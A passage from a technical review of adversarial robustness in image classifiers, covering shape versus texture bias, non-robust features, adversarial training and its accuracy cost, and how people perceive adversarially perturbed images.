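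Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that training can change the preference for texture. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. On ordinary photographs, its top five predictions included the right class for 82.6% of images, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The ordinary network scored only 16.4% on the repainted images. A network that could combine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels scored 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but 10.0% when trained and tested on repainted ones. Small patches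 of ordinary photographs therefore contain a lot of information about the class, and standard training does little to make a network learn anything beyond them.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the test images because the transferred texture also filled the background, which gave it more space than the shape, and often included colours and pieces of outline. Participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

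The textures were also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 88 people tried to identify the shape or the texture in such images. They scored 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. The preference for shape in the original experiment may therefore have arisen partly because people could not identify some of the textures.

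A percentage of shape choices also does not show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose among all the ImageNet classes, the networks identified an average of only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the original images. On new images made to show one cue clearly, they identified 46% of shapes and 63% of textures, so they can evidently use both cues.

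### Removing one cue at a time

A network may prefer texture when the two cues conflict and still depend heavily on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues measured this dependence by weakening one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths small variations but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the results. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept:

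| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the shuffling disrupted local shape, but only a fifth when the filter smoothed the texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture kept under local shuffling. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people.

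One weakness of this comparison is that the alterations may differ in severity. Shuffling 36 pieces also scatters the background and creates false edges between the pieces, so it may remove more class information than the smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of alteration on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within classes. Their damage index is

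1 − J(altered images) / J(clean images)

If an alteration lowers J from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25. At similar index values, all five CNNs tested kept less accuracy when a blur weakened texture than when a warped grid distorted shape. This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

The reversal is not conclusive, because Jiang and colleagues also altered the images differently. They warped images instead of shuffling them, and their blur weakened edges as well as texture. In a representative test, blurring reduced the match between the edge gradients of the altered and original images to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the loss they attribute to texture could therefore come from shape. Their index also measures only what the hand-designed features capture, which may differ from what a network uses.

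For CNNs, the ranking of shape and texture therefore depends on how the experimenter weakens each cue. The effect of training is better established, since both the experiment with repainted photographs and the comparison of two ResNet-50s show that one architecture can rely on different evidence after different training. Among newer designs, Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than CNNs under both alterations. ConvNeXtV2, a CNN from 2023, also did well in the earlier test. Burgert and colleagues found that the task matters too, with networks for medical images depending more on colour and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

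These results do not show that texture is a non-robust feature. Replacing cat fur with elephant skin changes pixels by far more than 8/255, and people can see the difference. A network that relies on texture may be using evidence that a small perturbation cannot reverse.

### Photographs that only one network classifies correctly

A more direct way to study non-robust features in ordinary images is to compare a standard network with a robust one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Jammers*, using the 50,000 unperturbed images of the ImageNet validation set. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one trained to resist perturbations of Euclidean length 1. Such perturbations are small for images of this size, equivalent to changing every pixel value by less than one level out of 255.

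They sorted the images by which network classified them correctly, then removed high frequencies with a filter and tested the standard network again. The filter's radius is the highest frequency it keeps. A radius of 50 keeps about 16% of the frequencies, and a radius of 30 keeps about 6%.

| Correct on the original image | Images | Share | Standard network before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
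| Both networks | 33,071 | 66.1% | 100% | 85.1% (radius 50) |
| Only the standard network | 5,002 | 10.0% | 100% | 23.7% (radius 30) |
| Only the robust network | 2,140 | 4.3% | 0% | 31.8% (radius 50) |
| Neither network | 9,787 | 19.6% | 0% | – |

Filtering corrected nearly a third of the standard network's errors on images that only the robust network had classified correctly. Filtering also made the standard network misclassify about three quarters of the images that only it had classified correctly, although these images received a harsher filter, which explains part of the difference. Cropping images and enlarging their centres similarly corrected some errors in the first group and caused errors in the second.

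Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 images the "Jammed Set". In their account, these images contain fine patterns that point to a wrong class and override the evidence for the true one. The robust network is less sensitive to such patterns, so it classifies the images correctly.

They also tested whether the patterns mislead the network on their own. They combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairs. When they recombined a jammed image's own high and low frequencies, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time. They conclude that the patterns mislead the network only when aligned with the structure of their own image, an effect they call "spectral-spatial locking".

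The transplant shows that these patterns do not work like a universal perturbation, but it is weaker evidence for locking. The standard network classified 85.1% of the receiving images correctly without any high frequencies, so a transplanted pattern had to overcome strong evidence for the correct label. A useful comparison would be to transplant high frequencies from correctly classified images and count how often the network gave the receiving image the donor's label. If that also happened in only a fraction of a percent of pairs, the low rate would not be specific to jammed images. *Natural Jammers* does not report such a comparison.

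### How much of the recovery comes from selection

The larger problem is that the groups were chosen partly by the standard network's own results. By definition, it is wrong on every jammed image and right on every image that only it classified correctly. Almost any alteration that changes some of its answers would therefore raise its accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second.

Suppose 1,000 images are so close to a decision boundary that the network classifies each one correctly on a random half of all slightly different crops, and that it misclassifies 500 of the original images. A slight crop corrects about 250 of these errors and causes about 250 new ones among the other 500 images. The total stays about the same and about half the errors are now on different images, even though no image contains a misleading pattern.

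Zhang and colleagues observed something very similar. After they cropped 2% from the edges and resized the images, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images were no longer jammed, and 873 others became jammed. They call this the "Substitution Paradox" and take it as evidence that jamming is a lasting property of the network and data together. But borderline images would produce the same turnover, so the result fits either explanation.

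In the paper's controls, cropping corrected errors with all six resizing methods tested. Painting over a 2% border instead of cropping it also corrected errors, so the effect is unlikely to come from one resizing method. The 99.9% result shows that splitting and recombining an image's frequencies does not itself change the label. None of these controls tests the effect of selecting images by their errors.

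*Natural Jammers* does not report two comparisons that would test whether its result depends on the robust network. One is to train a second standard network from different starting weights, then filter the images that only this second network classifies correctly. If the first standard network then classified about 31.8% of them correctly, the result would not depend on the robust network. The other is to filter the 9,787 images that both the standard and robust networks misclassified and check whether filtering corrects fewer errors, although these images may simply be harder.

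Some evidence suggests that the errors are not all near-ties. On the jammed images, the standard network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 52%, which is fairly high for a choice among 1,000 classes, though lower than its 66% average on the images that only it classified correctly. The groups also depend strongly on the networks used. The overlap between groups, measured as the number of images in both divided by the number in either, was 0.40 to 0.47 when only the robust network's budget changed, and typically below 0.15 between architectures. A misleading pattern would therefore have to be specific to a network, much like the quirks that Nakkiran's attack exploited.

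A standard network gave the true class for about 680 images, 31.8% of the jammed group, once the high frequencies were removed. The low frequencies in these images contained enough information for the network to identify the class without retraining. Fine detail contributed to the original errors on these images, but the results do not show how many of those errors involved a consistent pattern of a wrong class. The filter would not help as a general remedy, because it caused nearly 5,000 new errors among the images that both networks had classified correctly.

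### Whether non-robust means high-frequency

Zhang and colleagues describe non-robust features as subtle high-frequency patterns. Non-robustness and high frequency often occur together, but they are different properties. Frequency describes how finely a pattern varies across an image, while whether a feature is non-robust depends on how large a perturbation within the budget is compared with the feature's normal variation.

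The statistics of photographs explain why the properties often coincide. If power falls with the square of frequency, the typical strength of a pattern is inversely proportional to its frequency. A perturbation of fixed Euclidean length is then ten times larger relative to normal variation at ten times the frequency. In the earlier model with two Gaussian classes, attacks concentrated on the directions in which the data vary least. In photographs, those directions are mostly fine patterns.

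Mean brightness has the lowest frequency of any image feature, but it can still be non-robust. It was robust in the earlier worked example, where its standard deviation was 0.125. Suppose the photographs in another dataset all have nearly the same exposure, so the standard deviation is only 0.03. A perturbation of 8/255 would then reduce the feature's usefulness by 1.05, which is more than the maximum usefulness of 1, so an attacker could always reverse the feature.

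High-frequency features can also be robust. Suppose one class consists of checkerboards of black and white pixels and the other of plain grey squares. The checkerboard has the highest frequency an image can contain, yet changing each pixel value by 8/255 leaves it almost intact.

Experiments also suggest that robust features tend to be low-frequency and non-robust ones high-frequency, with exceptions. In the supplement to *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) argue that noise mainly corrupts non-robust features, whereas fog and changes of contrast mainly corrupt robust ones. This fits the tendency, because fog and contrast alter an image smoothly over large areas. The main exception is the low-frequency attack on diffusion purifiers by Kassis and colleagues, which shows that an attack does not need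 high frequencies. However, that attack had no per-pixel limit, so it does not show that smooth attacks work equally well within the usual limit.

Jo and Bengio trained a network on low-pass filtered images, and it learned to classify without the highest frequencies. They did not attack this network, so their result does not show that training on blurred images defends against perturbations. An attacker could still look for fragile features among the frequencies that the filter kept.

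## What adversarial training recovers, and at what cost

Unlike filtering, adversarial training doesn't require a researcher to choose beforehand which cues to remove. Any pattern that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget becomes a poor guide to the label during training, so the network learns to rely on other patterns.

In 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published models with AutoAttack, listed a standard network that classified 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but none after an attack of 8/255. A similar network, adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, scored 87.14% on ordinary images and 44.04% under attack.

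### One training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained some of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks so far. In its basic form, a training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random perturbation of at most 8/255 to every pixel value.
2. Run PGD for ten steps, moving each value by 2/255 at a time and keeping it within 8/255 of the original.
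3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.

Eight steps can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so ten are enough to recover from a bad random start. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer work.

The last step of Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only the perturbed images. Bartoldson and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, which adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed versions. They multiplied the penalty by 5. A larger multiplier favours robustness over accuracy on clean images.

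The attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced total computation by 8–25% by training on clean images first and starting the attacks later. The resulting networks were about as robust as those attacked from the start, and more accurate on clean images.

In the earlier example with a linear score and mean brightness, a perturbation of 8/255 leaves the score slightly worse than guessing, while brightness keeps about two thirds of its usefulness. Training on attacked images therefore shifts the network's weight from the score to brightness. The perturbed images contain the brightness evidence however the network is trained, but standard training does not favor it over the score.

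For a network that is nearly linear around each image, this preference takes a simple form. The worst perturbation raises the loss by epsilon for every unit of gradient, so

loss on x + delta ≈ loss on x + epsilon · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for pixel value i. Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training plus a charge for sensitivity. In the example, the sum of absolute gradients is 30.7 for the score and 8 for brightness, once both have the same variance. At 8/255 the charges are 0.96 and 0.25, compared with a usefulness of 0.90 and 0.80 on clean images, so only brightness is worth more than it costs.

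### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

If standard networks are vulnerable because their training images contain useful non-robust features, ordinary training on images without those features should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10.

To build the dataset, they first trained a robust network adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. They then altered random photographs until each had nearly the same robust features as a training image x, and gave it x's label. Finally, they trained a new network on these images without any attacks. Li and colleagues later used images built in the same way, but without matching a robust network's features, to study training without labels.

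The starting image still contributes its own fragile patterns, but these do not predict the label because the image was chosen at random. The patterns that do predict the label are mostly the ones the robust network uses. The earlier dataset, built from a standard network's features, is the control. Ilyas and colleagues also made versions of both datasets starting from random noise instead of photographs.

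| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, L2 0.25 | Under attack, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust features, starting from photographs | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from robust features, starting from noise | Standard | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
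| Rebuilt from standard features, starting from photographs | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from standard features, starting from noise | Standard | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The two datasets that started from photographs gave similar clean accuracy, but only the one built from robust features gave any real robustness. The training method was the same, so the difference has to come from the images. The robustness held up under stronger attacks. Accuracy at the smaller budget settled at about 48% with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, and with a different loss function.

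That is still far below the 82.48% of the adversarially trained network. At an L2 budget of 0.25, the new network scored 77.33% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. About half of this loss of robustness comes from moving to unfamiliar images, and the other half from moving from rebuilt images to ordinary ones.

The experiment does not remove the need for adversarial training, because the first robust network must be trained that way. The objection that the new network merely copies the first has the same answer as for the fixed-rule images, and the result again held with different architectures.

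### Gradients and inverted features

Feature inversion also shows what each network's features preserve. The procedure starts from noise and adjusts it until the network's features match those of a photograph. With the robust network, the resulting images resembled the original photographs. With the standard network they did not, even though they had nearly the same features as the photographs.

Input gradients differ in a similar way. The gradient of the loss, displayed as a picture, shows which pixels affect the network's answer most. A standard network's gradient tends to look like random speckle. Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2018 that a robust network's gradient is easier to interpret and tends to follow the visible object. This may be because adversarial training penalizes sensitivity. Faint weights scattered over thousands of pixels add a large penalty relative to the evidence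 they provide, so mostly the large differences between classes remain. In the model with two Gaussian classes, the best perturbation likewise turned towards the line between the class means when the classifier became robust.

Such pictures have encouraged the view that robust networks process images much as people do. In their 2020 review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described this view as not yet confirmed. A recognisable gradient shows that a network uses visible patterns, but the network's boundary between two classes may still differ from the one people use.

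Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences in four robust ImageNet networks. The two largest, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, have almost 200 million parameters each. For every pair of networks, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two networks classified differently, such as one as "lion" and the other as "race car". They made 1,008 of these pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. The networks matched an individual's choice 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0–86.8% of the time.

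The first of these figures shows only that none of the four networks is much closer to people than the others. Each picture splits two networks, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person, and the four have to average 50% however human-like they are. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen because robust networks disagree about them, so even this comparison is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

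Adversarial training seems to bring networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues report that, in earlier work with small images, people tended to agree with the robust network when it and a standard network classified an image differently. They also cite a 2026 study in which images optimised on robust networks controlled neurons in other primates more strongly than images optimised on standard networks. These results could both hold even if a robust network classified some images differently from a person.

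### The cost on ordinary images

A network that gives up predictive cues usually becomes less accurate on unperturbed images. The figures that Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet show how this cost grows with the budget used in training:

| Training budget | ResNet-18, clean accuracy | ResNet-50, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 69.76% | 76.15% |
| L2, 0.5 | 65.5% | 73.2% |
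| L2, 1 | 62.3% | 70.4% |
| L2, 3 | 53.1% | 62.8% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 52.5% | 63.9% |

The larger network loses less accuracy at every budget. At an L2 budget of 1, accuracy falls by 7.4 points for ResNet-18, 5.7 for ResNet-50 and 5.1 for a wider version of ResNet-50. These losses are net of the images that adversarial training corrects. At a budget of 3, it made ResNet-50 misclassify 8,463 images that the standard network had classified correctly, and corrected 1,807 others.

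Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with standard ones. He points out that papers on robustness rarely report what the same architecture achieves without adversarial training, which hides how much the training lowers clean accuracy. The last column below shows how much clean accuracy differs, on average, from that of a standard network with the same or a closely related architecture. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

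| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Difference from standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |

For about half the models, Bunzel could not find a standard result for the exact architecture and used one for a related architecture. Without those models, the CIFAR-100 figure is −14.0 and the others change by at most about half a point.

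Only two robust models beat their standard counterparts, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison used networks whose architectures didn't match exactly, and no robust model in that group beat a standard network with an identical architecture. The standard ImageNet network was trained with an older recipe, so a better-trained one might have beaten the robust model.

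### Whether the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness can conflict with accuracy even with unlimited data, using a model that divides features into robust and non-robust ones.

Suppose every image of a cat or a dog has one strong cue and a hundred weak ones. The strong cue is always +1 or −1 and indicates the right animal 90% of the time. Each weak cue averages 0.3 in the direction of the right animal, with a standard deviation of 1, so together the weak cues are right 99.9% of the time. An attacker can change every cue by 0.6. This is too little to reverse the strong cue, but it moves the average of each weak cue to 0.3 in the direction of the wrong animal, so a dog's weak cues look exactly like a cat's.

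An image whose strong cue indicates a dog and whose weak cues indicate a cat could be an unperturbed cat, because one cat in ten has a misleading strong cue. It could also be a dog after an attack, because nine dogs in ten look like this once the attacker has changed their weak cues. No classifier can distinguish the two cases. Answering "cat" gains up to ten points of accuracy on unperturbed images and loses up to 90 under attack. Each point of clean accuracy above 90% therefore lowers robust accuracy by about nine points.

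The conclusion depends on the strong cue being wrong for some images. If that cue were always right, a classifier could ignore the weak cues and be perfectly accurate with or without an attack. Ilyas and colleagues give a counterexample of this sort, in which standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier and only adversarial training produces one that is both accurate and robust. So non-robust features alone do not make a loss of accuracy unavoidable.

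Robustness requires some loss of accuracy only if unperturbed images of one class coincide with attacked images of another. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in photograph datasets and found almost no such overlap at the usual perturbation budgets, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for nearly all the images in those datasets. Most of the loss must therefore come from the difficulty of learning such a classifier from a limited number of examples.

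The 2020 leaderboard on RobustBench supports this explanation. One paper listed two networks with the same architecture, both tested on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5. The network trained without additional images scored 90.90% on clean images and 74.50% under attack, while the one trained with them scored 94.74% and 80.53%. The additional images improved both figures, and clean accuracy almost equalled the 94.78% of the leaderboard's standard network. But that network was smaller and had no additional images, so a fair comparison would probably still show some loss of clean accuracy.

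Adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy, but by less than it once did. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, MixedNUTS has the highest clean accuracy, about 95.2%. It combines a robust classifier with a standard one to recover some of the accuracy that non-robust features provide.

### Labels that no longer quite fit

At every training step, the perturbed image x + delta keeps the label of the original image x. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this label is often slightly wrong. Suppose an ideal judge is certain that a photograph shows a cat, but gives "cat" a probability of only 0.9 after the perturbation because the image has become more ambiguous. The training label still gives "cat" a probability of 1. Over many such images, this has the same effect as mislabelling about 10% of them.

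Label noise in this sense means that the perturbed image no longer justifies complete certainty about its class, not that the perturbation has destroyed the true class. At a probability of 0.9, "cat" is still by far the best answer.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels when the attacker computes perturbations from the ideal judge's own probabilities. Apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, the bound is

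(epsilon/2) · (1 − q) · (σ_m/L) − (epsilon²/4) · σ_M

q is the average probability that the ideal judge gives to the label of a clean image. The other constants describe how steeply these probabilities change around an image (L) and how sharply they curve (σ_m and σ_M). Doubling a small budget roughly doubles the bound, and raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 halves its first term. If every clean image were unambiguous, q would be 1 and the theorem would not guarantee any label noise. The argument therefore applies mainly to datasets in which some clean images are ambiguous.

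The label noise could explain robust overfitting, a persistent problem in which the network's robust accuracy on test images starts to fall after a certain number of passes through the training images, even though the training loss keeps falling. A network first learns patterns that many images share. Later it fits individual labels, including some that are more certain than the perturbed images justify, by bending its decision boundary around single images. This can harm robustness because memorising one wrong label makes all the similar images nearby easier to attack, as Nakkiran's example with black and white images showed.

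Dong and colleagues tested the explanation on CIFAR-10 in several ways:

- They perturbed 5,000 training images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on them without further attacks. It overfitted clearly at a budget of 16/255. A network trained on the unperturbed images did not.
- Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting, even at a size of 80/255.
- In adversarial training itself, overfitting faded at small budgets. It was also weaker when they used only images that a group of networks classified with high confidence.
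- When they trained a large network for more than 1,000 passes, its robust test error rose and then fell again. Standard training shows the same pattern, known as double descent, when many labels are wrong.

The results for budget and image quality match the bound's predictions. The comparison with Gaussian noise is less convincing, because strong noise also makes images ambiguous. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network lost about a third of its accuracy at a similar noise level. Another explanation is that delta contains patterns of a wrong class, which the network learns to associate with the true class because of the training labels. That would resemble the poisoning experiment of Fowl and colleagues, in which the label matched the photograph but not the perturbation. Noise contains no such patterns, so it would not have this effect.

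Dong and colleagues' remedy suits either explanation. They replaced the fixed labels with an already robust network's predicted probabilities for the perturbed images, after adjusting how confident those predictions were. They report that this reduced overfitting and improved robustness across several datasets and architectures.

### The best robust accuracy so far

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports the best RobustBench results. It takes adversarially trained networks and adds an operation that suppresses small variations of each feature around its mean. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. Bunzel still lists the CIFAR-10 network as the most robust in July 2026, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. On ImageNet, Reznik and colleagues report a slightly higher 62.3% for Swin-L, but they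 used a sample of 1,000 images, where chance alone can move the result by a point or two.

The 75.28% figure is a provisional measure of security. An added operation that suppresses small variations might also make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network equally robust to other attacks. AutoAttack can miss this weakness, and *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to test such models with adaptive attacks.

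The figure is firmer evidence about the images. AutoAttack counts a test image as robust only if none of its attacks changes the network's correct answer, so this network still classified about three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after every attack. A later attack may defeat the network with different perturbations, but the images perturbed by AutoAttack will still have been classifiable. Even if the network guessed correctly on one in ten of the images that contained no usable information about their class, at least 72.5% of the images must have contained such information.

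Label leaking could explain some of this accuracy, but probably not much, because it disappeared in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments when the attack took many steps.

The remaining quarter of the images may also have kept their class, since a better network might classify them correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise the figure. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with

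L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. With unlimited, perfectly realistic images, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. They attribute the last 10% to perturbed images that people misread as well.

Their best network reached about 74% accuracy on perturbed images after training on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. They predict that getting close to 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as that network needed. This prediction extends far beyond anything they measured, and a better training method could change it. If the prediction is roughly right, many of the perturbed images that today's best network misclassifies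 still contain enough information to identify their true class.

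## What people see in perturbed images

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, no matter how large the networks and training sets become. To find out what causes this limit, they showed people the perturbed images that their best network got wrong. People provide a useful second test of whether the class can still be recognised, because the attacker computed the perturbations to fool a network, not people. Other researchers have tested whether the perturbation makes an image look more like the target class to people, or whether people can recognise a shape in the perturbation itself.

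### Images that people also misread

The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time, and misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team chose one of the ten classes for each of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 did the same. The team members worked at their own pace and classified the clean versions afterwards.

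On average, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the perturbed images, and GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. Random guessing would be correct for 10%. Most of these images therefore still contained class information that the network had missed.

The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. This gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole perturbed test set, close to the limit they had predicted for networks. They attribute the remaining errors to the attack.

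The network misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images even without a perturbation, so many of the photographs were hard to begin with. People misread at least a tenth of the clean versions, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points missing from the human estimate. The estimate also relies on an untested assumption about the other 7,371 images, and any human errors on those would lower it. It does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them.

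The match with the predicted limit is also looser than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two formulas that can describe training on perfectly realistic generated images. The lowest possible loss is 0.48 in one and 0.52 in the other, which correspond to accuracy limits of about 90% and 87% under their conversion. With images from one of their better generators, the first formula gives only about 84%. The human test makes a limit below 100% plausible, but three viewers and an extrapolation are not enough to determine its value.

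### Invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues call a perturbed image invalid if it no longer visibly shows its labelled class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of four viewers (three people and GPT-4) named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. They counted the other 727 images as invalid.

For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because they seem to show an object of another class. The rest are ambiguous and show no clear object. But the validity test uses only the perturbed version, so a photograph that was unrecognisable before it was perturbed also counts as invalid.

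A network with human-like vision would lose benchmark points on these images. Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. But the revised score favours this network, because every removed image was one of its errors and nobody checked whether people could recognise the images it had classified correctly.

A fixed list of invalid images may also not suit other networks, because a perturbation's effect on people depends on the network the attacker used. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compared perturbations of small Euclidean length from standard and robust networks. People's category choices stayed highly stable under perturbations from standard networks, but perturbations from robust networks strongly disrupted those choices and could steer people towards a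 category selected in advance. Attacks may therefore produce more invalid images as networks become more robust, even if the budget stays at 8/255.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks on a defence that combines predictions from several image resolutions. It reported that successful perturbations of up to 8/255 "not infrequently" affected human perception in similar ways. This observation is informal, so it is evidence that invalid images exist but not of how common they are.

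Whether an invalid image has lost its true class depends on what the class means. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are nearly seven times the perturbation budget apart. Even if a perturbed horse now looks like a dog, it is still far closer to the original photograph than to typical photographs of dogs. Someone with a copy of the original could identify it easily, but someone without one has to judge by appearance and may reasonably answer "dog". Invalid images show that a small perturbation can remove class information that people can use, but not that it removes all class information.

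### Choices after a brief glimpse

If an image still clearly shows a cat, asking people to name it reveals little about any faint dog pattern in the perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task harder by showing each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns. The 38 viewers chose between two classes in each session: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

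The researchers could not compute perturbations directly against the viewers' visual systems, so they computed them against neural networks and relied on the effect transferring to people. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then computed each perturbation to fool all ten at once. Each pixel could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is four times the usual limit and large enough for people to notice.

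In one condition, with a perturbation budget of 40 levels, neither answer was correct. A viewer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only degraded the picture, people should choose the target class half the time. They chose it significantly more often in all three pairs of classes, and the effect was largest for spiders and snakes.

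Another condition tested whether a perturbation could lead people to reject the right answer. The control used the same perturbation turned upside down, so it kept its size and overall statistics but no longer matched the details of the photograph. The upside-down version changed the predictions of two separate test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most people were less accurate with the upright version than with the upside-down one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables.

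*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports between 4 and 9 percentage points more errors than with the upside-down control. Its first experiment has the same number of viewers as the earlier study, both in total and for each pair of classes, so it appears to use the same data and should not count as a replication.

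The upside-down control shows that the perturbation's alignment with the photograph matters, but not that the perturbation contains a dog on its own. Strengthening an edge already in the photograph, for instance, works only in the right place. The perturbation may also hide details that distinguish the true class. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, errors were still higher with the upright perturbation, at 13.5% compared with 8.9%. They acknowledge that some of the original effect could come from hidden details. The condition with no correct answer is better evidence for a signal of the target class, because hiding parts of an aeroplane would not by itself favour "dog" over "cat".

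### Choices without a time limit

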